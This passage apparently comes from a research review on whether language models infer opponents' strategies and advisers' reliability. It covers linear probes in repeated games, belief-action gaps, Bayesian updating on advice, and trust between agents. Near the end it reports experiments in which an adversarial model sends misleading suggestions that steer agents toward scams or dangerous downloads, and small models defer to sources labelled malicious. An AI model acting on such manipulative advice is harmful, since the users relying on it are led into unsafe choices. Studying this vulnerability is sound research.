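| None | 0.50 | 0.46 | 3.82 | 4.09 |
| A | 0.69 | 0.52 | 4.09 | 3.96 |
| A, A | 0.84 | 0.57 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
| A, A, B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 4.13 | 3.93 |

The model should start with B and switch to A after the opponent's first move.

### Three games and three open models

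Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game. In the matrix games, which resemble the example, two players choose A or B at the same time for up to 30 rounds, and the opponent's strategy stays fixed. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for three rounds without seeing the others' cards. In The Chameleon, a party game, three of the four players know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

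The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations just before its move and compared the beliefs they decoded with the model's answers to direct questions. The decoded beliefs were more accurate for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity, and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone). They were not more accurate for the secret word, where the researchers had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own vectors for the candidate words.

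The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because in the matrix games they learned from about 2,600 games with known answers, while the model answered without such training. If the opponent's only move so far is A, a model that uses the raw frequency will estimate a 100% chance of A. Because the researchers drew the strategies evenly from all possibilities, the best estimate is 67%, which a trained probe can learn to give.

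A probe might also do the inference itself, using a record of moves stored in the activations. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in Llama's prompt. It estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, as expected, since the strategy is close to the fraction of A moves. But it did no better than chance on the opponent's type and the equilibrium, while the probe did much better. Inferring the type requires combining the number of A and B moves with the probabilities stated for each type, which a weighted sum of the raw inputs can't do. So Llama seems to have carried out at least part of this calculation.

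Estimates of the opponent's type were worse in harder versions of the problem. With the larger models, probes identified the type more than 75% of the time when each type had one strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out the strategies, accuracy sometimes came close to chance. A more powerful probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's simplicity can't fully explain it.

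Even 75% may be a good score, because some pairs of types are hard to tell apart. With the probabilities in the example, an ideal observer would name the right type 85% of the time after eight rounds. If the types instead played A with probabilities 0.45 and 0.55, it would be right only 61% of the time.

### Memory and updating during a game

If an opponent's strategy is fixed, a move in round 7 is as informative about it as a move in round 1. Sobotka and colleagues tested how accessible each earlier move was in Llama's activations at round 15 by training a separate probe for each move and counting how much training it needed. Probes for the first and latest moves became almost perfect after about 20 passes through the data, while those for the middle rounds took the longest.

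Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end. That would work only if the moves that are easiest to decode also influence the model's play the most, which this experiment didn't measure.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between a model's updates and the correct ones. For decoded beliefs, it fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. Stated beliefs were less coherent than decoded ones at first, and their coherence also declined. In the matrix games, Llama's decoded beliefs shifted by about the right amount after new moves in early rounds, but increasingly too little in later ones.

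One possible explanation is that the model tracks how often the opponent plays A instead of adding up the evidence for each type. In the example, every A should add 0.81 to the log-odds of the second type, whether it comes in round 4 or round 21. But an A in round 4 raises the frequency from 0.67 to 0.75 if two of the first three moves were A, while an A in round 21 raises it only from 0.70 to 0.71 if 14 of the first 20 were. An estimate based on frequency would therefore react less to each new move as the game goes on. Sobotka and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

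In poker and The Chameleon, the correct update depends on how probable a bet or clue is under each hypothesis. The researchers took those probabilities from the language models themselves, and they may not match how players behave. The results for these games therefore show whether a model updates consistently with those probabilities.

### From the estimate to the move

To test whether the decoded beliefs affect play, Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations, which should make the model act as if it faced a different opponent. They then checked whether its choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent actually played that way. In the matrix games, the choices moved closer in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. The rate was around chance for gpt-oss in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon, although in that game they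 could steer only with the cruder readout of the secret word.

They also calculated that a model would have a higher expected payoff in about 95% of the matrix games if it always chose the best response to its own decoded belief. That figure overstates the problem because the comparison is with the probabilities the model gives to both actions, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as having room for improvement.

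Llama's own play covered 34% of the distance between choosing at random and playing perfectly, while best responses to its decoded beliefs would have covered about 97%. Sobotka and colleagues still found a gap when they replaced the model's probabilities with its single most probable action, so occasional random choices don't fully explain it.

But some of this loss comes from failing to use the payoff table, rather than from misusing a belief about the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A better estimate of the opponent would not help a model that plays A there.

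Llama also favoured the letter A. When the best response was called A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probability was lower and varied widely. Listing B first didn't change this. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

The gap is smaller in some newer models. The researchers could test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, because OpenAI doesn't give access to its activations. Best responses to those beliefs would have improved on its play in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, mostly avoided the letter bias. Their updates also became less coherent over the rounds, but more slowly.

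Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, define the gap as the expected value a model loses by not choosing the best action under its decoded belief:

gap = max_a E[value of action a] − E[value of the action taken]

In the example, a model that has seen A, A, B and plays B has a gap of 4.13 − 3.93 = 0.20 points. Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss 20B in a maze with no opponent. Its average gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after, even though the decoded belief about its position had become less certain. However, they inferred how much the model valued each position from its moves, and before reasoning these values predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap before reasoning may therefore partly reflect poor estimates of those values. Stronger evidence of a gap comes from three cases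 in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

Other tasks show similar mismatches. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that a model's written reasoning identified the best slot machine 89% of the time, but the model often played a different one. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear probe separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the hazards.

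### Belief and action in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long text before they move, so researchers can see when their beliefs change. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek play 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

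The model played 50 games against each of five kinds of opponent. One always cooperated, one always defected and one moved at random. Tit-for-tat began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The "grim" opponent cooperated until the model first defected, and defected from then on.

Defection earns more against the three opponents that ignore the model's moves. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation is better if the game is likely to continue. The prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, so steady cooperation earns an expected 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points. Permanent defection earns 5 points once and then 1 per round, or about 7.3 in expectation. The same calculation applies to the grim opponent until the model first defects, after which the model should keep defecting.

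The researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence and used multiple-choice questions to measure the model's stated belief about the opponent's type and its intended next move.

| Opponent | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
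| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Against the random opponent, the model usually made the best move without identifying its opponent's strategy, because it tended to defect when uncertain and defection happened to be right. The same tendency hurt its play against tit-for-tat, where reasoning halved its chance of making the best move.

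Changes in belief tended to precede changes in the intended action. For every type of opponent, a shift in belief predicted a later shift in action better than the reverse. The belief settled 29% of the way through the median trace against the opponent that always defected, and 88% through against tit-for-tat. The intended action settled only at about 98%.

This order is expected if the belief guides the action, but it may also partly reflect the prompt, which told the model to think about what its opponent was likely to do and what action would serve it best. In Okcu's maze, the preferred action settled about halfway through the reasoning, and individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action.

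In many of its mistakes against tit-for-tat, the model abandoned a correct answer. Of the rounds where it ended with the wrong opponent, 94.6% had the right one earlier in the trace. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat reached almost 1 around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model revisited one of its own earlier defections. Eight sentences later, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

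The 94.6% figure is less striking than it sounds because the model already named tit-for-tat about half the time before reasoning. Its answers also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the right one was likely to come up at some point in a long trace. Still, the model had the same nine completed rounds in its context throughout the tenth-round trace, so the reversal there came from rereading evidence it already had.

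### When opponents look the same

Some of the wrong identifications may not have been errors, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, the opponent could be one that always defects, a tit-for-tat player, or a grim player that the model had already provoked. A random opponent would defect ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries. If all five types started out equally probable, the first three should now have a probability of almost exactly one third each. The opening rounds could have ruled out the opponent that always defects, but they are no longer in the prompt.

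A model that confidently answers "always defects" in this position is wrong only to be confident, since two other answers are equally good. It could learn more by cooperating once, because only tit-for-tat would cooperate in return. If it cooperates now, defects while it waits for the reply, and then plays the best strategy against whichever opponent the reply reveals, its expected total at the payoffs in the prompt is about 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 for defecting forever. The best decision is therefore to cooperate now, even though the evidence doesn't identify the opponent.

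After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, an opponent that always cooperates looks identical to one that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The model can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation if the opponent plays grim trigger.

When the rounds in the prompt don't distinguish between opponents, the true label is a poor standard for judging a model's belief. A fairer standard is the Bayesian posterior given those rounds. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube don't report it, although they acknowledge that the ten-round window can make opponents indistinguishable.

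### Good play and poor forecasts

Success in a game is weak evidence that a player has estimated the opponent's strategy accurately, because different beliefs often lead to the same move. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, study this with a hide-and-seek game. Each player picks one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the picks match, and the hider wins if they differ. A seeker should pick the first place whether they think the hider has a 51% or a 99% chance of picking it.

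The main opponents were programs that formed an explicit belief about the model's next move and updated it after each round. The researchers could therefore score the model's estimates of two hidden quantities: the probability that the opponent would pick a given place and the opponent's belief about the model. They calculated the average squared error and compared it with the error from always answering 0.5.

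Training Qwen 2.5 7B on good moves improved its play against the most sophisticated of these opponents in training. But the trained model's forecasts of the opponent's moves had a squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for the constant guess, which means a typical forecast missed the true probability by about 0.36 and the constant guess missed it by about 0.23. The model's estimates of the opponent's belief were also worse than the constant guess, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.011. GPT-5.4, without special training, did worse than the constant guess too when it reported the opponent's belief (0.027 compared with 0.013).

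As in the film-rating task in BayesBench, overconfidence can make an informative estimate score worse than an uninformative one, which could explain some of these results. But it can't explain Qwen's forecasts of the opponent's moves, because they tended to fall when the true probability rose.

When Xie, Zhao and Wilson gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief instead of its own estimate, it chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. This suggests that the model mostly struggled to work out the belief from the record. But using the true belief is easy in this game, because a hider who expects the model to search the first location will probably choose the second. The 54 decisions also came from only six matches.

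The true belief at one moment may not be enough to predict these opponents' later moves. The researchers constructed cases in which two opponents had the same current probability but would update differently after the next move. Several hidden states can also fit the same short record, so a model could predict the next move well without identifying the correct state.

Other results are more favourable to the models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned about it at different depths. It scored higher than human participants against all three and did best against the most sophisticated one. However, its prompt included the last ten rounds, while the people had to rely on memory. Sohail and colleagues also fitted a psychological model to GPT-5's choices, and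 the fit implied that GPT-5 usually identified its opponent's level correctly. But they inferred GPT-5's beliefs from the same choices those beliefs are supposed to explain, so the beliefs aren't independent evidence of an internal estimate.

Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work while an employer decides whether to inspect. Having a model predict the employer's move before choosing its own raised the payoffs of all three models they tested with and without this step. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance. Without the prediction step, DeepSeek had worked in only 1% of rounds, which an employer that adapts could easily exploit. The step may have helped DeepSeek mainly by making its play less predictable.

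### Unused belief or mere information

Suppose a probe of the model's activations yields an accurate estimate of the opponent's strategy, but the model still plays badly. The model may have a belief and use it poorly, like a card player who knows her opponent is bluffing but folds out of habit. Or the activations may contain information from which a researcher can construct an estimate, even though the model itself has no belief about the opponent.

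Sobotka and colleagues argue that the two readings are largely equivalent for their purposes. The accurate estimate is available when the model chooses its move, in a form that the next part of the network could use. If the model relies on a less accurate representation, it still fails to use the better one and loses points. This is a good answer for someone who wants to build a better player, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to guide behaviour, and information that plays no part in choosing the move fails that requirement.

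The matrix games provide some evidence that the models form a belief about the opponent but use it poorly. Changing the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy shifted the models' moves in the right direction more often than chance. Sobotka and colleagues traced Llama's processing layer by layer and found that the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30 and remained decodable in later layers. The model's next move became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. This order is consistent with the model inferring the type and then using it, but doesn't prove that it did. The preference for the letter A shows that something unrelated to the opponent can override a good estimate.

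The hardest version of the type problem supports the other reading, at least for beliefs about types. There, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time even though its activations revealed the least about the opponent's type. It could have done this by combining the payoffs with how often the opponent had played A, without forming a view of the type. The prompt also listed fewer candidate strategies than in the easier versions, which may have removed a distraction. Either way, a model can have a belief about the opponent's next move without having one about the opponent's type.

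Games where the decoded belief is wrong could help separate the two readings. If the model uses that belief, it should tend to make the move that would be best if the belief were true. If its moves fit the opponent's actual record instead, something other than the decoded belief is guiding them.

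## Judging how reliable a counterpart is

An opponent's move in a repeated game and a user's choice of flight are facts once they appear in the transcript. When the warehouse adviser writes that the truck will be late, the transcript establishes only that the adviser wrote this. The message is evidence about the truck, and its strength depends on how reliable the adviser is. It is also evidence about the adviser's reliability, because a careful person seldom predicts things that were improbable to begin with. The model has to infer both from the same message, often before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

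### Updating on a claim and its source together

With Bayes' rule, the model can assign a probability to each combination of claim and adviser:

P(claim, type | message) ∝ P(claim) × P(type) × P(message | claim, type)

This assumes the adviser's type doesn't affect whether the truck is late. Suppose one truck in ten is late, the adviser is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time), and the adviser says "late".

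| Truck | Adviser | Prior | Probability of saying "late" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Careful | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.132 |
| Late | Guessing | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| On time | Careful | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.132 |
| On time | Guessing | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.662 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The probability of a late truck rises from 0.10 to 0.21, while the probability that the adviser is careful falls from 0.50 to 0.26. The probability of "careful" then rises to 0.64 if the truck is late and falls to 0.17 if it is on time. Updating only after the outcome was known would have given the same two figures, so 0.26 is a provisional estimate.

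How much less reliable the adviser seems depends on what the model already believed about trucks. If the model had thought late and punctual trucks were equally common, the message would not have changed its estimate of the adviser. If the adviser had said "on time" in the example, the probability of "careful" would have risen to 0.62. An adviser can therefore seem more reliable just by repeating what the model already believes.

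This misleads the model when its own estimate is wrong. Suppose that roadworks now delay nine trucks in ten, but the model still treats the figure as fixed at one in ten. Each warning of a delay multiplies the odds that the adviser is careful by 0.36. After three correct warnings, with no feedback on the outcomes, the model's probability that the adviser is careful falls to 0.04.

People also seem to need to see outcomes to judge how reliable an adviser is. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an AI adviser that had previously been either helpful or unhelpful. They relied more on the helpful one only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

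A second adviser can partly make up for missing outcomes. If the second adviser, just as unknown and working independently, also says "late", the probability of a late truck rises to 0.38 and the probability that the first adviser is careful recovers from 0.26 to 0.35. If the second adviser is only repeating the first, neither probability should change.

### Competence, honesty and motive

The careful adviser and the guessing adviser differ only in competence, since both say what they think. But an adviser who knows when the truck is coming may have reasons to say something else. In the psychological research that Chu and Huang draw on, the qualities people perceive in a partner include benevolence and integrity as well as ability, and the decision to depend on the partner is separate from these perceptions.

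A liar who knows the answer 90% of the time and always says the opposite of what they believe is right 10% of the time, so when they say "late", the model should divide the odds of a late truck by nine. Once the model has identified this adviser, they are as informative as the careful one, while the guesser remains useless. A model that could only vary how much it trusts an adviser would miss this information, because at its lowest level of trust it would ignore the liar. A cleverer liar could tell the truth about small deliveries and lie about an expensive one, and their record on small deliveries would then give no warning.

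Motive can also make one statement from a person much more credible than another, so a single hit rate can't describe their reliability. Suppose the adviser earns a commission on express couriers and predicts "late" for 98% of trucks that turn out late and 80% of those that arrive on time. Their warning multiplies the odds of a late truck by only about 1.2. But if they say "on time", against their own interest, the odds of a punctual truck go up tenfold.

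Small models can trust an unreliable source too much even when the prompt states how often it is right. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tested Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. Both models moved substantially towards the suggestion even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time, which is chance, or never. They could treat a hint as negative evidence, since they moved away from an option when the hint said the answer was *not* that option. But they didn't infer that a suggestion from a source that was never right was evidence against the suggested option. Even a suggestion attributed to an openly malicious source had a small effect in favour of the suggested option.

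Larger models take some account of a speaker's motives. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models could account well for a speaker's incentives in controlled tasks but did so less reliably with realistic material such as online advertisements.

### Learning from a record

A counterpart's reliability is easiest to judge when the record includes outcomes. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two forecasters in a fictional village. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models rated a new forecast as more credible when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Bayes' rule gives a gap of 36 points if high and low water are equally common and every hit rate is equally probable at the start.

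It is less clear how far a forecaster's record on rivers should extend to other subjects. Guan had the same forecasters explain events in the village, such as a recurring fever. When the explanation was a hidden natural cause, five of the models gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points, and the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, gave only 3. When the explanation involved spirits, the advantage was never more than 6 points. The models' very low initial credence in such claims doesn't explain most of this gap. When Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where spirits are taken to exist, their starting credence rose well above the bottom of the scale, but the gap between natural and spiritual explanations closed for only one of those five models.

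The forecaster's account of their method also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water, their advantage on natural causes shrank by about 5 to 18 points, even though their record was the same. This is reasonable, because how someone came to be right affects whether they will be right about something else.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to name the most reliable of four peers without an answer key. The model saw only how each peer had answered five earlier questions. In the adversarial version, the same language model wrote all four peers' answers. One peer always argued for the right answer, and the other three argued for wrong answers based on small errors.

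DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked the right peer at least 93% of the time on general questions and 85% to 93% of the time on graduate-level science. The small Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, picked correctly 82% to 99% of the time on the general questions. On the science questions they were right only 40% to 53% of the time, where chance is 25%, even after training that rewarded them for naming the right peer. This is probably because they didn't know enough science to tell which of the old answers were right. The science test had only 40 questions, so its percentages are rough.

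Zhou and colleagues tested whether models use such a record by reversing the peers' roles on the final question. The peer with the good record gave a wrong answer, and a peer with a bad record gave the right one. A model that relies on the record should do much worse.

Two models with 3 billion parameters were given the record and the new question in one prompt. They did barely worse when they could read the peers' reasoning. On maths problems, for example, Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. Zhou and colleagues had trained both models on this kind of task, but the models had learned to compare the current arguments and mostly ignore the record.

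Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first read only the record and wrote a summary of each peer's reliability, then answered the new question with the summary in place of the record. When the roles were reversed, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7% on the general questions, so the summary clearly guided its answers. GPT-5-mini fell only from 85.6% to 81.1%. It scores 80% without any peers, so it was probably relying mainly on its own knowledge.

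Gemini's loss is less alarming than it looks, because deferring to a peer with five right answers out of five is about as likely to give the right answer as Gemini answering alone. Gemini alone gets 85.6% of these questions right, and if every hit rate was equally probable at the start, such a peer has a 6/7 chance, or 86%, of being right next time. The models were also practically told to use the peer's record, so these results show that large models can use one, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

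### Trust as the checks a model doesn't buy

A model can call a partner reliable and still check everything that partner does. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how much a model spends on checks in a game. Four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each can solve the puzzle for one part. An agent can spend a coin to check another agent's puzzle, volunteer a password, or pass. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Three of the agents are copies of the model being tested. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when it is right.

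Some models check more than others no matter who they work with, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no information about earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 |
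| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 |

The first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%, but much of this drop came from checking teammates other than D less often. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made only 7% of its checks on D, or about 0.2 per game, so nearly all of its reduction came from checking copies of itself less. The total number of checks therefore reflects a model's confidence in its team more than its estimate of one partner.

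The models' checks after D made a mistake are better evidence of how they judged D. When D failed only in the first game, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks directed at D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models kept the share at about a quarter. This isn't necessarily careless, because the agents are never shown that D's answer is wrong. They see a volunteer die, or two conflicting answers to one puzzle, and a death alone doesn't reveal which of the three borrowed parts was wrong. When D failed in both of the first two games, the Claude models directed more than half of their checks at D.

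The timing of the failures also mattered. Sonnet spent 57% of its checks on D after failures in games 1 and 2, but 24% when the failures came in games 1 and 5. A Bayesian would give the later failure at least as much weight, whether or not D's reliability could change. The 24% average includes three games played before the second failure, but those are too few to explain the gap. The agents carried a written summary from game to game, and Chen suggests that they turn two failures in a row, but not scattered ones, into a story about an unreliable partner.

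Chen ran each condition with D only five or ten times and makes no claim about what the models represent internally. But the results show that constant checking can be a bad policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hardly learned to check less, had the lowest survival rate, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened because no agent volunteered.

### How much reliance the evidence justifies

Chen's game has no exact answer for how much checking is right. Chu and Huang built 324 scenarios that do, covering 23 kinds of collaboration such as reviewing plans and resolving conflicting advice. The prompt states every probability and cost, and the model makes three decisions in a row. For a history *h* and an action *a*, the expected total cost is

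Q(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

where *o* is the feedback the model might get and V is the expected cost of making the best choices from then on. Chu and Huang calculated this for every possible history, working back from the last decision.

In one scenario, a partner can do three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each type, the partner independently has a 0.70 probability of being good and is otherwise weak. It succeeds 90% of the time on types it is good at and 30% of the time on types it is weak at. The model can delegate a job and see the result, or pay for a backup that always succeeds but provides no evidence about the partner. A success on the first job raises the probability that the partner is good at X to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875, and a failure lowers it to 0.07/0.28 = 0.25.

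A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or weak with equal probability. If the first job succeeded, the probability that the partner is good at X falls from 0.875 to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, which gives the last job a 73.5% chance of success. Failure on that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate. If the first job failed, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should buy the backup. The result of job Y shouldn't affect this decision.

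OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios (96.9%). Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence or the rules. The best action changed in 31 pairs and stayed the same in the other five.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Changed or kept its choice as it should (of 36) | Best choice in both histories (of 36) |
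|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 36 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 33 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 36 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 35 | 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 32 | 29 |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Sonnet correctly changed or kept their choice in every pair but didn't always choose the best action. In one pair, the best policy was to keep a partner on the standard contract after good work and move them to a more expensive performance contract after bad work. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after good work and an even safer guaranteed contract after bad work. Both models would have passed a test that checked only whether their choice changed.

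#### Checks that can't change the decision

A check is worth buying only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the warehouse model can either act on the adviser's answer, which costs 100 if the answer is wrong, or pay for an alternative that always works. Before deciding, the model can pay to check whether one of the adviser's old answers was right. The expected loss from acting on the advice is 30 before the check, and it would fall to 24 if the old answer was right or rise to 43 if it was wrong.

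If the alternative costs 45, the check would move the probability of "careful" to 0.64 or 0.17, but the model should take the advice either way, so the check is worth nothing. If the alternative costs 40, a bad result would make the model switch to the alternative, saving about 3.3. The probability of a bad result is 0.3, so the check is worth about 1.

Chu and Huang used 74 scenarios in which the model could test one of two contributors before work began. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of these, but the seven models together ran 108 needless tests in them. Sonnet ran 29, Gemini 26 and Sol none. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test would have had no value even if it were free. In the others, it was worth less than its fee. One test cost 0.30 and reduced later expected costs by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol ran it.

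Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner when nobody had labelled them as tests. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more at first but revealed how good a partner was. For instance, a model planning a delivery could reserve routes from two advisers or rely on one. Reserving both cost slightly less at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the model would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser showed whether that adviser was right, which reduced total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68.

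Sol took the informative step in all 15 scenarios, Sonnet in one and Haiku in none. But when seven of these scenarios offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought it every time. Sonnet could evidently recognise the value of information about a partner, but not when it came as a by-product of the work.

#### Supplying the exact posterior

These errors could come from a wrong estimate of the partner or from using a correct estimate badly. To separate the two, Chu and Huang reran 24 of the scenarios with the exact posterior in the prompt at every decision.

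When Chu and Huang compared decisions with identical histories, GPT-6 Luna corrected four errors and made three new ones. Haiku corrected six and made five. Qwen's fully correct scenarios rose from 12 to 20, but its original reply had been unusable in six of the eight decisions it corrected. The extra information may simply have helped it give a valid answer. Chu and Huang ran each scenario once per condition, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

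A better estimate of the partner was not enough, at least for Luna and Haiku. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 needed almost nothing beyond the opponent's true belief, but here the model must also work out what it will lose two decisions later by taking each action.

Sol's score shows that a current model can turn a partner's record into nearly perfect decisions when the prompt contains all the rules. Real colleagues don't come with stated hit rates, and a model would first have to estimate those. (A later section describes a protocol for testing that.)

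### When the model has only a label

Often the model has no track record for a counterpart, only a description such as "an expert". In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered. The group was always unanimous, and the researchers randomly made its answer correct half the time.

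In a reading task, the four models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine experts 36.5% of the time, and the same wrong answer as a group of nine other language models 16.0% of the time. On moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as other language models. Some of this agreement would have happened anyway, since the models also made mistakes without any advice.

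When one human and one language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer. If the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the human's answer, depending on the task, but if the human was a friend, most were towards the language model's.

Following the experts was not irrational, because only the researchers knew that the experts were right half the time, and each prompt contained a single question, so the models had no record to learn from. Nine independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would justify a shift of 12.5 in log-odds. Llama 3.3 70B, the one model whose probabilities Bajaj and Tiganj could read, shifted by 8.0 towards nine experts who were wrong. The experiment measures the model's prior about experts, as Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge when they distinguish sensitivity to framing from learning about reliability. A test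 of updating would check whether the expert label loses its influence once an expert has been wrong several times.

Some source labels, such as the names of news outlets, should carry information about reliability that the model learned in training. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models for a number, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio, then told them that a named news outlet gave a different figure. They scored each outlet's reliability with a composite of published ratings. For the same question and the same degree of error, the more reliable outlet produced the larger change in the model's answer only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. The outlet's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, though both effects were tiny.

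Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each outlet before revising their answers. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. The size of the revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, compared with 0.09 for the published ratings. The models' ratings were therefore only partly accurate, and their revisions only partly followed those ratings. Most of the 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer and larger ones were no better at favouring reliable outlets.

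### Advice meant to mislead

An adviser who wants the model to fail is a harder test than a mislabelled expert, because they can choose their words to suit the situation. Robinson and colleagues gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security hole. A second model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and sent suggestions. Its hidden instructions were either to help or to mislead. (Users who merely insist, or who invent statistics, come up in the next section.)

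Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered the success rate by about 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by about 20. Models that solved more tasks without advice were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. The figures for any single model are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1, for one that worked completely against the goal, to 1, for the best possible one. The average rating was −0.47 for misleading suggestions and 0.54 for helpful ones. The models could often tell bad advice from good when asked, but they followed much of the bad advice when they weren't asked to rate it. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust. Alternatively, the models may not have evaluated the suggestions until they were asked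 to.

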